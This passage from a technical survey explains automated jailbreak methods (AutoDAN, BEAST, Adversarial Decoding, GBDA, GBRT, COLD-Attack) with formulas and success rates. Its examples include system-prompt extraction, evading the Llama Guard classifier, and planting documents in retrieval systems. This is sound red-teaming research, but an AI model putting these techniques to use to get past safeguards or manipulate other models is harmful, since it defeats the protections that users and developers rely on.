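Steps 1 to 4 form an inner loop that takes about four rounds per token. The outer loop can continue for more than 200 tokens. After adding each token, it converts the prompt back to text and tokenizes it again, so that the tokens in the search match those the target model will receive from a user.

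AutoDAN differs from GCG with a perplexity penalty in using log probability to choose its shortlist. The GCG version considers readability only at the exact scoring step, when the gradient may already have excluded every readable token. On Vicuna-7B, its suffixes had an average perplexity of 1,143, compared with 12 for AutoDAN. When Zhu and colleagues removed readability from AutoDAN's shortlist, perplexity rose above 100. Removing the attack score from either selection step brought success close to zero.

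Step 3 has the same form as FUDGE's formula in logarithms, except that the target model replaces the classifier and its score is weighted. Zhu and colleagues compare it to the watermarking scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), which adds a constant to the logits of a "green list" of tokens so that the model uses them more often. AutoDAN instead gives each token its own bonus.

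A different method, also called AutoDAN, came out in the same month. In *AutoDAN: Generating Stealthy Jailbreak Prompts on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) use a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates a population of prompts and keeps the best. The algorithm needs human-written prompts to start from, while Zhu and colleagues' method begins with an empty suffix. Guo and colleagues call the two methods AutoDAN-Zhu and AutoDAN-Liu in their comparisons.

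### Where a bonus changes the choice

The watermarking comparison explains why simple addition works well. Suppose the attack score gives one token a bonus of 2 over the others. The text so far is "Answer like a" at the first position below and "Answer like a sailor as soon as" at the second. The last two columns give the chance that each token is selected from the three candidates.

| Next token | Log probability | Bonus | Total | Chance before | Chance after |
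|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| friend | −1.4 | 0 | −1.4 | 37% | 13% |
| teacher | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 33% | 11% |
| sailor | −1.6 | 2 | 0.4 | 30% | 76% |
| possible | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 | 99.7% | 99.1% |
| you | −6 | 0 | −6 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| sailors | −7 | 2 | −5 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

After "Answer like a", the bonus moves "sailor" from last place to first. After "as soon as", the same bonus makes "sailors" about seven times as likely, but the word is still almost never chosen. The bonus therefore has more effect at high-entropy positions like the first, where many next words are plausible, than at low-entropy positions like the second, and the search needs no rule to distinguish them.

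This protection fails if the bonus exceeds 6.98, which would put "sailors" ahead of "possible". Raising the weight w enough would produce such a bonus. Zhu and colleagues report that small weights give ineffective prompts and very large weights give unreadable ones. They had to choose a larger weight for Llama-2-7B-Chat than for their other target models, and perplexity rose with it.

Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, multiply the bonus by the standard deviation of all the logits at that position, so that its size suits whichever language model writes the prompt. This shouldn't undo the effect in the table, because one dominant token barely changes the standard deviation in a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

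### From one training request to many

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a suffix found for one request also works on others. They ran each search on a single request from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, then attached the suffix to 25 requests not used in the search. On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN and GCG both succeeded every time on the original request. On the unseen requests, AutoDAN succeeded 77.6% of the time, GCG 44.0%, and GCG with the perplexity penalty 34.4%.

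A likely explanation is that fluent text tends to express an instruction, and instructions apply to more than one question. "Answer like a sailor" should work for the weather in Porto as well as Lisbon, whereas a string of unrelated tokens may depend on how the model happens to process the word "Lisbon". But penalised GCG's low score suggests that lowering perplexity is not enough if the result is still far from ordinary prose.

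AutoDAN's advantage disappeared when the search used 25 training requests instead of one. GCG then reached 96.4% on unseen requests and AutoDAN 88.0%. This fits the idea that readability makes up for scarce data, since a suffix that has to work on 25 requests can't rely on the quirks of one. The later results in *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) fit it less well. With a larger training set, AutoDAN still beat GCG on unseen requests to Vicuna-7B, by 63.2% to 36.7%, though not on every model tested.

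All these rates come from string matching, which counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Zhu and colleagues checked this method by reading 200 of Vicuna-7B's responses to AutoDAN prompts. String matching gave a success rate of 97.0%, while the human readers gave 85.8%. An error of that size would not close the 34-point gap in the single-request test unless string matching overstated AutoDAN's success rate far more than GCG's. The check can't rule this out because it included no GCG prompts.

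The prompts also used strategies that were not part of the objective, which rewards only likely text and a likely target response. Some prompts moved the request into an unusual setting, such as fiction, a foreign language or a programming task. Others gave many detailed instructions about format and sources. People who write such prompts by hand use the same strategies. Zhu and colleagues connect these strategies to two known weaknesses of safety training, which covers unusual settings poorly and can conflict with the model's training to follow detailed instructions.

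The result is striking because the search started from nothing and arrived at techniques people had worked out by trial and error. But it may be partly rediscovering human prompts. Vicuna, the language model behind the search, learned from conversations that users had shared online, and some of those users were probably trying the same techniques. The log-probability term then favours text that resembles the model's training data.

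With a different target response, the same algorithm can serve a different purpose. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues searched for a prompt that would make a model repeat its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer places before a conversation. They set the target response to the first 16 tokens of those instructions and searched over 25 examples. On 25 new examples, the resulting prompts recovered the instructions from Vicuna-7B 95.6% of the time, while simply asking for them worked 2.0% of the time.

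### The price of writing from left to right

AutoDAN is slow because it scores many candidates, which takes 2,048 evaluations of the target model for each new token by Paulus and colleagues' count. Guo and colleagues measured 355 minutes per prompt on Vicuna-7B, more than twice as long as GCG, but Paulus and colleagues found that the two methods took about equally long to search for a single suffix to use with many requests (6.0 and 5.6 hours).

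Paulus and colleagues conclude that token gradients "are *not* crucial" for finding readable adversarial prompts. Their system, AdvPrompter, draws 48 candidates from a language model and scores them exactly, without gradients. But the model that proposes the candidates was trained on earlier successful suffixes, and before that training its prompts were worse than AutoDAN's. So the experiments show that a trained proposal model can replace the gradient, but leave open how well an untrained one would do. *Adversarial Decoding* (2024) also uses no gradients. It generates readable documents meant to rank highly in a search system or to influence a model that reads them, using only a language model's logits and the outputs of the search system's encoder.

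Guo and colleagues found less variety in AutoDAN's prompts than in those from *COLD-Attack*. On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN scored 0.48 and *COLD-Attack* 0.79 on a scale where higher scores mean fewer repeated phrases across prompts. Zhu and colleagues describe AutoDAN's prompts as diverse, and the sampling in step 4 might be expected to make them so. A heavy weight on the attack score could explain the lower variety, since it widens the differences between candidates until sampling nearly always returns the top one.

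Text after the insertion point causes another problem. If the new words must fit between the Lisbon question and "please answer cheerfully", they should lead naturally into that last phrase. AutoDAN's attack loss can account for the phrase because the target model processes the whole prompt before responding, but its readability score can't, because it measures only how well each token follows the text before it. Guo and colleagues make this criticism, and argue more generally that writing token by token limits a searcher's control. For instance, a paraphrase has to match the meaning of an entire sentence, which is hard to judge from its first three words.

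The same difficulty affects the attack score. FUDGE's classifier estimates how the finished text will turn out, while AutoDAN scores an unfinished prompt as if it were complete. Suppose the attack loss is 7.6 for the Lisbon question alone. Adding "Answer nautically" lowers it to 5.0, while adding "Answer like" lowers it only to 7.5. After "Answer", the search will therefore favor "nautically" over "like", even though "Answer like a sailor" would lower the loss to 2.0. The cancellation that makes FUDGE exact in theory also fails for AutoDAN, so it would not sample from p(x | y) even with unlimited computing time.

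This matters less for adversarial prompts because they can stop anywhere. A line of iambic pentameter has to end on its tenth syllable, but the target model will respond to a suffix of any length, so the score of an unfinished prompt is exactly right if the search stops there. Zhu and colleagues save the intermediate prompts from each run and select the one with the highest success rate on the training requests. On Vicuna-7B, the best one usually had fewer than 50 tokens.

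Ma and colleagues score a prompt only once it is complete. They run it through an image generator, score the resulting picture, and assign that score to every token in the prompt. Each token's average score over many prompts becomes its bonus in later ones. This method needs no access to the image generator's weights, but it treats a word as equally useful wherever it appears. For example, "sailor" would earn the same bonus in "answer like a sailor" as in "never answer like a sailor".

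AutoDAN still can't undo a bad choice. Once it has chosen "nautically", that word stays, and every later token has to follow from it. Paulus and colleagues found that picking the best token at each position often led to a worse finished prompt, and they got markedly better results by keeping several partial prompts as candidates.

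## Constrained beam search: keeping several partial prompts

Beam search guards against a bad early choice by developing several partial texts, called beams, at the same time. Each round extends every beam with several possible next tokens, scores all the extended texts, and keeps the best k overall. With k = 1 this is greedy search. Ordinary text generation uses log probability as the score, while a search for adversarial prompts can use the attack loss or a mixture of the two.

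Suppose the prompt so far is the Lisbon question followed by "Answer", and the target response is again "Ahoy there". The search tries three next words in the first round and then two for each beam, and keeps the texts with the lowest attack loss.

| Round | Candidates after "Answer", with attack loss | One beam keeps | Three beams keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nautically 5.0; like 7.5; briefly 7.7 | nautically | all three |
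| 2 | nautically please 4.9; nautically today 5.1; like a 7.2; like this 7.6; briefly please 7.8; briefly today 7.9 | nautically please | nautically please; nautically today; like a |
| 3 | like a sailor 2.0; nautically please now 4.8; four others between 4.9 and 7.4 | nautically please now | like a sailor, and two others |

With one beam, the search can only extend the single partial prompt it has kept, so it ends at a loss of 4.8, where the target model gives "Ahoy there" a probability of about 0.8%. With three beams, it reaches "Answer like a sailor", which lowers the loss to 2.0 and raises the probability to 13.5%. "Answer like" was a poor prompt by itself, and the search kept it only because it had room for three partial prompts.

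### Required words and a look ahead

Researchers in controllable generation turned beam search into a tool for enforcing rules about words. Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroLogic Decoding*, accept any rule that combines required and forbidden phrases with "and", "or" and "not". A recipe might have to satisfy

garlic ∧ (steak ∨ beef) ∧ ¬pork

Each part joined by ∧ is a clause. The goal is to find the most probable text that satisfies every clause. The algorithm approximates this by subtracting a large penalty from a text's score for each clause it fails.

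In each round, NeuroLogic discards candidates that can no longer satisfy the constraints, such as a recipe that mentions pork when pork is forbidden. It also discards those that fall too far behind in probability or number of satisfied clauses. It groups the rest by which clauses they satisfy, then fills the beams by taking the best candidate from each group in turn. Within a group, a text that contains the start of a required phrase gets partial credit, so "apple" counts as half of "apple tree". Without the groups, texts that included the easy words early would crowd out texts that were progressing toward a hard one.

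On CommonGen, a benchmark in which models write a sentence containing about four given words, a fine-tuned GPT-2 included 82.2% of the words with ordinary beam search and 97.7% with NeuroLogic. Earlier constrained methods also passed 97%, but their sentences scored worse than those from ordinary beam search. GPT-2 without fine-tuning ignored the given words, but NeuroLogic raised its coverage from 8.3% to 96.0%. The number of language-model calls NeuroLogic makes doesn't grow with the number of constraints, whereas an older method that kept separate beams for every combination of satisfied constraints would need 1,024 sets of beams for ten required words.

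NeuroLogic still ranks candidates by what they contain so far. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroLogic A*esque Decoding*, added an estimate of what comes next, an idea they took from the A* path-finding algorithm:

score = score so far + estimated future score

Suppose a sentence must contain "snow", and "summer" is slightly more likely than "winter" as the next word. The algorithm continues both versions for a few tokens, checks how probable "snow" becomes along the way, and then chooses "winter". Human raters could agree, disagree or stay neutral on the quality of each sentence, and they gave the off-the-shelf GPT-2 an average of 2.70 with this lookahead and 2.50 without it.

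A lookahead would be harder to use on the attack loss. The algorithm can read the probability of "snow" from the language model at every position, even if the continuation never uses the word, but the attack loss depends on the words the continuation contains. In the earlier example, the most likely continuation of "Answer like" is "a friend", which doesn't make "Ahoy there" more likely, while "sailor" follows "Answer like a" only about one time in five. The search would therefore have to sample several continuations of each candidate and run the target model on all of them.

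### ALICE: a classifier's opinion as a soft constraint

*Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) used an adversarial version of beam search to look for texts that a model rates as similar to a given text although the two are unrelated. Its most readable variant uses gradients to shortlist next words and ranks partial texts by a weighted sum of the similarity score and log probability. When a system had to pick a reply in a dialogue, it ranked these texts first 86% of the time, compared with 99% for texts generated without regard to readability.

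Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *TOXIGEN*, used a similar sum to improve hate-speech detectors, which often flag harmless sentences that mention minority groups and miss hostile ones that contain no slurs. They had GPT-3 write 274,186 sentences about 13 groups, roughly half of them from hostile examples and half from benign ones. For 14,174 of these they used ALICE, a beam search that ranks each next token by

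λ₁ · log p(token | text so far) + λ₂ · log p_classifier(chosen label | text so far + token)

A classifier's probability can guide the search because it can rise a little with each token, whereas a required word is either present or absent. ALICE gives GPT-3 hostile examples to imitate but favours text that the classifier labels "benign", so the search tends towards hostile sentences that the classifier misses. Using benign examples and favouring the "hostile" label instead produces false alarms, which are benign sentences that the classifier flags as hostile.

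HateBERT was the detector in the loop. In a paired test, ALICE and ordinary sampling each generated one sentence for the same 125 prompts, and HateBERT misclassified 26.4% of ALICE's sentences (33) and 16.8% of the others (21). In a larger sample of 8,960 sentences, not matched by prompt, HateBERT missed 59.0% of ALICE's toxic sentences and 26.9% of the ordinary ones. False alarms on benign sentences differed less, at 15.5% for ALICE and 11.4% for ordinary sampling.

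In a test set of 792 sentences from both methods, a majority of annotators took 90.5% for human writing. On a scale from 1 (benign) to 5 (very offensive), sentences from hostile prompts averaged 2.97 with ALICE and 3.75 without it. Pushing the detector towards "benign" had often made the text itself more benign, and in those cases the detector was right. In the larger sample, however, sentences from hostile prompts were judged toxic more often with ALICE (66.9%) than without it (57.9%). The first toxicity comparison is fairer because it is paired, but it includes only 62 hostile prompts.

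It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the classifier. ALICE's sentences had an average perplexity of 23.5 under GPT-2, compared with 105.3 for the sampled ones, but this gap is expected because beam search favors probable text more than sampling does. Hartvigsen and colleagues compared ALICE only with sampling, so beam search itself may also account for some of the difference in HateBERT's errors.

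They then trained two detectors on the new data and tested them on three collections of human-written posts. The measure is AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random toxic post above a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing. These are averages over the three collections:

| Detector | Before training | ALICE sentences | Ordinary sentences | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
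| ToxDectRoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The data clearly helped, but the adversarial sentences were no better overall than an equal number of ordinary ones. Using both worked best, though that also meant more data.

### BEAST: fluency from the candidate pool

ALICE's score includes the language model's log probability. BEAST, the method Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) present in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, leaves that term out. It extends each beam with tokens sampled from the target model's next-token probabilities, then ranks the candidates only by how likely they make the target response. BEAST needs no gradients because it only runs the target model forwards.

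This keeps text readable where many words would fit, because an unlikely token seldom enters the pool. It works less well where only one word fits. After "Answer like a sailor as soon as", nearly all the probability belongs to "possible", but BEAST draws its tokens without replacement, so it has to fill the rest of the pool with words that don't fit. The ranking doesn't penalize those words, whereas AutoDAN's sum would have favored "possible". Sadasivan and colleagues report that, as expected, larger pools and more beams raise the success rate but make the prompts harder to read.

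They gave each search one minute on a single graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000, and used a hundred requests from AdvBench.

| Target model | Plain request | BEAST | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7% | 89% | 46% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 82% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 83% | 68% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0% | 9% | 2% |

An attack counted as successful if at least one of five responses contained no refusal phrase. This rule is lenient, but human raters who read 50 of the Vicuna-7B responses judged 96% of the attacks successful, close to the 98% from string matching in the same setting. Almost no attacks succeeded against LLaMA-2, the most carefully trained of these models, and doubling the time raised the success rate to only 12%.

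BEAST's widely quoted speed-up of 25 to 65 times is relative to gradient-based methods. With no time limit, Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN took 66 minutes per prompt on Vicuna-7B and succeeded 70% of the time, while BEAST took 2.65 minutes and succeeded 98% of the time. The ratio of those times is about 25, and comparing the 66 minutes with BEAST's one-minute budget gives the upper end of the range. Liu and colleagues' genetic AutoDAN took only 2.87 minutes and always succeeded, but it relied on human-written starting prompts and paid access to GPT-4.

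BEAST did much worse in a later test. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* replaced the one-minute limit with a larger compute budget, put a safety-focused system prompt before every request and tried ten models. BEAST succeeded 10% of the time on average, and 32% on Vicuna-13B. GCG averaged 28%. A random search that swaps tokens inside a handwritten template, also without gradients, averaged 89%, so the lack of gradients does not explain BEAST's low success rate.

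BEAST can also search for one suffix that works on many requests. It sums the target model's logits after each of ten requests and draws candidate tokens from the combined distribution, so a token has to be reasonably likely after all of them. The resulting suffixes were tested on 80 unseen requests and succeeded on 84% with Vicuna-7B and 68% with Vicuna-13B.

The same search made models less accurate when it used a different score. Sadasivan and colleagues looked for suffixes that make the target model's own answer improbable, and tested them on trivia questions that invite common misconceptions. Human raters found that Vicuna-7B's share of wrong answers rose from 37% to 52%, and LLaMA-2's from 41% to 53%. LLaMA-2's safety training, which had blocked nearly all the harmful requests, gave little protection against this attack.

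### Adversarial Decoding: adding up scores from several models

Many chat systems retrieve documents and pass them to a language model, so a planted document has to work on both the encoder that ranks documents and the model that receives them. These models usually divide text into different tokens, which makes their gradients hard to combine. *Adversarial Decoding* avoids this problem by passing text between the models. One language model proposes the most likely next tokens for each beam, each scoring model tokenizes the extended text in its own way and scores it, and the search ranks candidates by the sum of the scores.

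One score is always readability. The method asks a language model whether the text is readable and compares the logits for the two possible answers:

readability = (z_yes − z_no) / (z_yes + z_no)

A ceiling on this score stops the search from improving text that is already good enough. For retrieval, the other score is the average cosine similarity between the document's embedding and those of the queries it should match. For eliciting a harmful response, it measures how likely the target response is. For getting past Llama Guard, a model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe, it is the probability of "safe".

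| Objective | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted opinion about a brand | In the top five search results | 19.5% to 46.0%, depending on the encoder |
| Misinformation | In the top five for queries not used in the search | 33.5% to 43.0%, up from 4.5% to 17.0% without the added text |
| Harmful response | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Vicuna-7B | 73.5%, 66.5% and 72.5% |
| Harmful response that also passes Llama Guard | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% |

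The Llama Guard experiment shows most clearly why adding scores is useful. When the search used only the guard's score, 79% of its prompts passed the guard, but only 3.5% both passed and got a harmful response. Many had changed the request into a harmless one. When the search used only the attack score, most prompts got a harmful response but few passed the guard, and again only 3.5% did both. Using both scores raised that rate to 30%.

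Beam search was not solely responsible for the other results. In the opinion test, the instruction telling the reading model what to say was a fixed sentence, and the search wrote only the text that got the document retrieved. For harmful responses, the method put each request into a short fixed template before adding a suffix. *Adversarial Decoding* reports no success rate for the template alone, though the template may have a large effect. BEAST reached 64.5% on Llama 3.1 8B in these experiments, but 5% on the same model in the ten-model test. The two tests also used different system prompts.

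Hartvigsen and colleagues present ALICE as a variant of constrained beam search and cite NeuroLogic, and *Adversarial Decoding* discusses NeuroLogic as related work. Sadasivan and colleagues cite neither NeuroLogic nor ALICE, so they seem to have developed BEAST independently, though it is nearly the same algorithm.

### What one search costs

For harmful responses, *Adversarial Decoding* used 10 beams, 10 candidate tokens for each and prompts of 30 tokens:

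10 beams × 10 candidates × 30 rounds = 3,000 evaluations

The exact number is 2,910, because the first round has only one text to extend. AutoDAN's 2,048 evaluations per token would come to 61,440 over the same length, about 20 times as many. Each extra scoring model adds 3,000 evaluations, but the total stays far below GCG's.

The time depends more on the number of rounds. The 100 candidates in a round are independent, so a graphics card can score them in one batch, and only the 30 rounds must run in sequence. Candidates from the same beam also share all but their last token, so the model can store its activations for the shared part and process only the new token and whatever must follow it, such as the target response. Changing a word near the beginning would make the activations stored for all later tokens unusable.

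These savings help a searcher who can see output probabilities but not weights. They don't help with a service that returns only text, because BEAST and the jailbreaking score in *Adversarial Decoding* both need the probability of a chosen response. The retrieval attack avoids this problem because the searcher can privately run the model that proposes tokens.

### Near-duplicates and fixed beginnings

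Adding beams does not always add variety. With two beams in the opening example, the search would keep "like" in the first round but drop it in the second, because "nautically please" and "nautically today" both score better than "like a". The search would then have two versions of the same mediocre prompt. Over many rounds, all the beams tend to descend from a single early text, so ten beams may explore little more than one would.

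NeuroLogic's groups prevent this when several words are required, because texts that have satisfied different clauses don't compete directly. With a single attack loss, there are no such groups. A searcher could reserve places for prompts with different openings or meanings, but BEAST and *Adversarial Decoding* keep only the candidates with the best scores. A developer who wants many different failures would do better to run several searches from different starting points than to collect the final beams of a single search.

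Like AutoDAN, these methods can't change a word once it is in the text. A wider beam only delays the loss of better openings, and the computation it requires grows in proportion to its width.

Beam search can also revise complete sentences instead of building text from left to right. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) keeps a beam of complete sentences and looks for versions that translation systems handle badly. Like GCG, it uses gradients to find candidate replacements at any position. In each round, the search keeps the best-scoring versions and adds some random ones so that the beam doesn't fill up with near-copies. A second search then replaces further tokens to lower the perplexity.

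On 200 source texts, an automatic measure of translation quality fell from 0.93 to 0.82, compared with 0.86 when a language model replaced two words in each text to make it harder. Average perplexity hardly changed, from 69.3 to 68.5, but human ratings of 25 of the texts, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.0 to 2.4 for grammar and from 4.4 to 2.8 for plausibility. Ratings of the translations fell only from 3.8 to 3.4, with overlapping margins of error. Some of the added difficulty probably comes from source sentences that make little sense even in English. Allowing revisions also has a drawback, because the method again needs gradients, both from the model that estimates difficulty and from the one that measures perplexity.

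## Gradient-based sampling: relaxing the whole prompt into continuous values

Whether a sentence paraphrases another or leads smoothly into the next depends on all its words. Gradient-based methods therefore start from a complete draft of fixed length and update every position at once, so the first word can still change to suit the last. They replace the tokens with continuous values that gradient descent can adjust in small steps, then convert the result back into tokens.

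### Energies and Langevin dynamics

An energy function gives a text a low number when the text meets the requirements. Each requirement gets its own energy and its own weight:

E(x) = λ₁E₁(x) + λ₂E₂(x) + …, with p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

If one energy is −log p(x) under a language model, the other is the attack loss, and both weights are 1, then exp(−E(x)) equals p(x) · p_target(y | x), the same product as in the formula for control. Attack success is then one term in a sum, so a searcher can add another term for tone or vocabulary without changing the algorithm.

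Z is the total of exp(−E) over all possible texts. With twenty positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about 10⁹⁰ of them, so nobody can compute it. Langevin dynamics doesn't need Z, because it uses only the gradient of log p(x), and a constant has no gradient. The update is

x ← x − (α/2) · ∇E(x) + √α · ξ

where α is the step size and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. Take a single number u with energy u²/2. Without the noise, u slides to 0 and stays there. With it, u keeps moving, and after many small steps the values it has visited form a bell curve around 0, which is the distribution that exp(−u²/2) describes. The noise turns a search for one best answer into a way of drawing many good ones, and it can also carry the search out of a poor local minimum.

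This only works if x can move by small amounts. Researchers have tried three stand-ins for tokens.

| Stand-in at each position | Numbers needed | Conversion to words | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | One per vocabulary entry | Draw tokens at random from the probabilities | GBDA, 2021 |
| Logits | One per vocabulary entry | Take the highest logit among tokens a language model finds likely | COLD, 2022 |
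| Embedding | One per embedding dimension, far fewer | Move to the nearest token's embedding after every step | MuCoLa, 2022 |

### Token probabilities: GBDA

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Chuan Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, which uses gradient descent rather than Langevin dynamics to optimise a distribution over texts. A table with a row for each position and a column for each vocabulary entry gives every position its own token probabilities. The search adjusts the table until texts drawn from it succeed as attacks on the target model.

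Gradients can't pass through a random draw, so GBDA uses Gumbel-softmax, the same approximation as in DiffusionAttacker. It adds random noise g from a Gumbel distribution to each score θ in a row, divides by a temperature T, and applies the softmax:

weight of token j = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ)/T)

If "sun" has probability 0.6 and "rain" 0.4, the noise puts "sun" on top in 60% of draws, just as real sampling would. At a low temperature, the top token takes nearly all the weight, so each draw is almost a real token, but the formula remains differentiable. The target model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings.

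GBDA minimises a sum of three terms. The first is adversarial and reaches zero once the classifier scores a wrong label above the correct one by a set margin. The second, a language model's negative log probability, favours fluent text. The third favours similarity to the original, measured by matching each of its words with the closest counterpart in the new text. On a news classifier built on BERT, the attack cut accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% for an earlier word-substitution method. Accuracy under attack fell below 10% in almost every test, and the new texts scored high on similarity to the originals. High similarity doesn't guarantee that the correct label stayed the same, since inserting a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, as Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues point out. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had already introduced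 a learned attack on discrete text, the "Gumbel Attack".

The table is limited because each position draws its token independently. Suppose "New York" and "Los Angeles" would both work. If the table gives each first word and each second word a probability of 50%, it will produce "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. To keep the text fluent, the search has to settle on one city, which loses much of the variety that a distribution is meant to provide.

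GBDA did poorly against chat models in the string test of Zou and colleagues, and again when Guo and colleagues used it as a baseline for *COLD-Attack*. In the second test, its suffixes lowered the judged success rate on Vicuna-7B from 30% for the plain requests to 8%. The suffixes had a perplexity of 13,932, so this comparison probably left out the fluency term. Making a chat model begin its answer with a particular series of words is a much narrower goal than making a news classifier choose any wrong label from a short list.

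### Gradients from a safety classifier

The attack loss needs a target response written in advance. *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) introduces a method, GBRT, that does not. GBRT uses a safety classifier to score the target model's response, then backpropagates the gradient of that score through the classifier and the target model to the prompt.

The prompt is again a table of token probabilities. Gumbel-softmax turns it into nearly one-hot vectors, from which the target model computes logits for its first response token. Gumbel-softmax then turns those logits into a soft token, which goes back into the model to produce the next. The classifier receives the complete soft response, and gradient descent changes the prompt to lower the classifier's probability of "safe". All this has to fit in memory at once, so Wichers and colleagues used six-token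 prompts and four-token responses during the search.

They targeted a two-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA. They compared several variants of GBRT with a 2022 method by Perez and colleagues, which uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the prompts. They took 200 prompts from each method and used a separate, larger classifier to evaluate the responses. Two of the researchers also rated a sample of the prompts on a scale from 1 to 5.

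| Method | Unsafe, judged with the prompt | Unsafe, judged on the response alone | Coherence of prompts | Toxicity of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBRT | 33% | 12% | 1.73 | 3.16 |
| GBRT with a fluency term | 86% | 62% | 2.29 | 4.13 |
| GBRT, classifier given only the response | 42% | 57% | 1.35 | 1.85 |
| GBRT training a model to write prompts | 20% | 19% | 2.89 | 4.54 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11% | 12% | 5.00 | 1.00 |

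GBRT produced far more successful prompts than reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement-learning prompts were much better written. Every one in the sample got the top mark for coherence and the lowest for toxicity, so a well-meaning user might type them. They were repetitive, though, and doubling the sample from 200 to 400 raised the number of distinct successes only from 22 to 24. The best GBRT variant relied on hostile prompts, and a model's bad answers to those are less surprising. Wichers and colleagues also tried 500 to 1,000 settings for each GBRT variant and at most 40 for reinforcement learning, although each reinforcement-learning run took far longer.

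Adding the fluency term to GBRT made the attack more successful, which is unusual. Wichers and colleagues attribute this to greater variety among the prompts, since only distinct ones count. They also removed German words from the vocabulary for this variant, which raised its success on the response-only measure from 44% to 62%.

They removed the German text because the search had exploited a weakness in the classifier, which was trained mostly on English and sometimes labelled harmless German text unsafe. The gradient therefore led to German prompts that drew German replies. Plain GBRT also misled its own classifier, which rated 71% of its prompts successful, compared with only 33% for the independent one. Some prompts were so offensive that the search classifier labelled an innocuous reply unsafe. Hiding the prompt from the classifier removed that shortcut.

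Wichers and colleagues also used the prompts for defence. They trained the model to respond safely to 224 of them, then ran the search again. The success rate fell from 33% to 2% for plain GBRT and from 42% to 11% for the variant whose classifier judged only the response.

### Logits and embeddings: COLD and MuCoLa

Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, brought Langevin dynamics to controllable text generation. Their stand-in for a token is a full vector of logits. The fluency energy compares the softmax of these logits with the language model's own prediction for that position:

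E_flu = −Σᵢ Σᵥ p_LM(v | earlier soft tokens) · log softmax(ỹᵢ)(v)

Here ỹᵢ is the logit vector at position i, and v runs over the vocabulary. Another energy measures how well the generated text fits the text that follows it. In "The ___ has eight legs", this energy is the negative log probability of "has eight legs" given the soft word in the gap, and its gradient pushes that word towards "spider". A third energy decreases as the generated text overlaps more with chosen keywords or a reference sentence.

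After the last update, COLD converts the continuous sample into real tokens. Taking the token with the highest logit at each position often gives clumsy text, because the energies compete. COLD therefore works from left to right. At each position, it uses the language model to find the k most likely next tokens given those already chosen, then picks the one with the highest logit in the sample.

MuCoLa, which Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022) present in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, updates the embeddings directly. After every Langevin step, it replaces each vector with the nearest embedding of a real token. Without this projection, most low-energy solutions were garbled text. Embeddings also use less memory, allowing texts of 500 tokens, while vocabulary-sized vectors exhausted the memory of the largest graphics card tested once a text exceeded 20 tokens.

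Kumar and colleagues also replace fixed weights with thresholds. A user might require a toxicity score below 0.01, and the energy becomes

E(x) = −log p(x) + Σᵢ λᵢ · (fᵢ(x) − εᵢ)

where fᵢ is a score that should stay below εᵢ. The weight λᵢ grows while the text breaks the requirement and shrinks towards zero once the text meets it, after which only fluency matters. For the Lisbon question, a searcher could require an attack loss below 1, which means a probability above 37% for "Ahoy there", and otherwise ask for the most natural prompt. That avoids guessing how many units of fluency one unit of attack loss is worth.

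On CommonGen, MuCoLa covered 99.7% of the required words at a perplexity of 23.5, and COLD covered 94.5% at 55.0, but human readers rated NeuroLogic's beam search more fluent than either. MuCoLa was 15 to 20 times slower than ordinary left-to-right generation, and it requires all the models that supply energies to share one embedding table. MuCoLa also failed about 90% of the time when Kumar and colleagues asked for positive text containing a word typical of negative text. An energy function can combine any requirements, including ones that hardly any text can meet together. Requiring a prompt to make a harmful request and also get a willing answer from a carefully trained model may be such a combination.

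### COLD-Attack's energies and settings

*COLD-Attack* applies COLD to the list of tests described earlier. Each test becomes an energy:

- The attack energy is the attack loss.
- The fluency energy is the one from COLD, with the target model as the language model.
- The similarity energy compares the average token embeddings of the new prompt and the original request, as DiffusionAttacker does.
- The lexical energy rewards chosen keywords, such as "joyful" for a positive tone, or penalises unwanted phrases.

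The algorithm starts with a vector of logits for each position and repeats the Langevin update on the weighted sum, with strong noise at first and very little at the end. It then chooses words as COLD does. The attack loss affects the logits throughout the updates, but the algorithm doesn't check it again when choosing the final words.

Guo and colleagues use these parts in three settings. In the continuation setting, the search leaves the request unchanged and appends a fluent suffix, using the attack, fluency and lexical energies. In the paraphrase setting, the search rewrites the whole request and also uses the similarity energy. "What will the weather be in Lisbon tomorrow?" might become "What weather awaits us in the port of Lisbon tomorrow?" The paraphrase has no separate suffix, so a defender can't remove the attack by cutting off the end of the prompt.

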